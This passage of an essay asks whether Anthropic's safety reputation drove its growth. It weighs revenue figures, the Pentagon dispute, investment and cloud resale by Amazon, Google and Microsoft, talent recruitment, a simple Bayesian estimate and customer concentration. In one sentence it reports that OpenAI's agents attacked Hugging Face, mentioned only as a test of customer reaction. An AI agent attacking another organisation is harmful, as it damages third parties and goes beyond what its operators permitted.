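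OpenAI's results that quarter are more revealing. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% even though its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If many customers chose their AI supplier on safety, they should have held back in the quarter after the attack. Some may have been locked into contracts or attracted by the price cuts, but the attack's effect on demand can't have been large.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put its sales to government suppliers at risk, so it was a test of how customers react to a costly stand. The company's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, so the stand did no visible damage overall. But the growth was too fast, and had too many other causes, to show whether the stand won any customers.

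Money and distribution are further explanations for Anthropic's growth. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells Claude and competes with it. Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how closely these roles overlap. Amazon gained $53.4 billion before tax in one quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic's value rises. Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces grew about 17-fold in 2025 and its direct sales about 9-fold, calculated by applying the marketplaces' share to each year's revenue.

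Capital can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also raised a great deal, and its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic.

Safety may have helped indirectly by attracting talented people. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. If many strong researchers did the same and built better models as a result, safety would have increased sales even to buyers who didn't care about it. This is the most plausible way that safety could have caused the growth, and it wouldn't show up in anything customers report. Researchers turning down higher offers elsewhere to join Anthropic would be good evidence for it, especially if they joined before its shares became so valuable, because later recruits may have come for the shares rather than the mission.

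### One success among a few labs

Anthropic's growth refutes the claim that a lab founded over safety can't outgrow its parent, but it is much weaker evidence that being founded over safety helps a lab grow. Suppose caution made a safety-founded lab twice as likely to grow fastest as any one of its four rivals. Its chance of growing fastest would be 33%, compared with 20% if caution made no difference. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should be about 62% confident that caution helps after seeing the lab grow fastest.

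Luck with a few large customers can also affect which lab has more revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, they spent about $4.2 billion that quarter. Had they bought the same amount from OpenAI instead, the two labs' ranking would have reversed, with OpenAI booking $14.2 billion and Anthropic $12.7 billion.

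A larger comparison would need more labs with revenue. The neolabs are a possible starting point, since some founders stress safety more than others and the group isn't yet limited to labs that succeeded. But most, including Safe Superintelligence, have nothing to sell yet.
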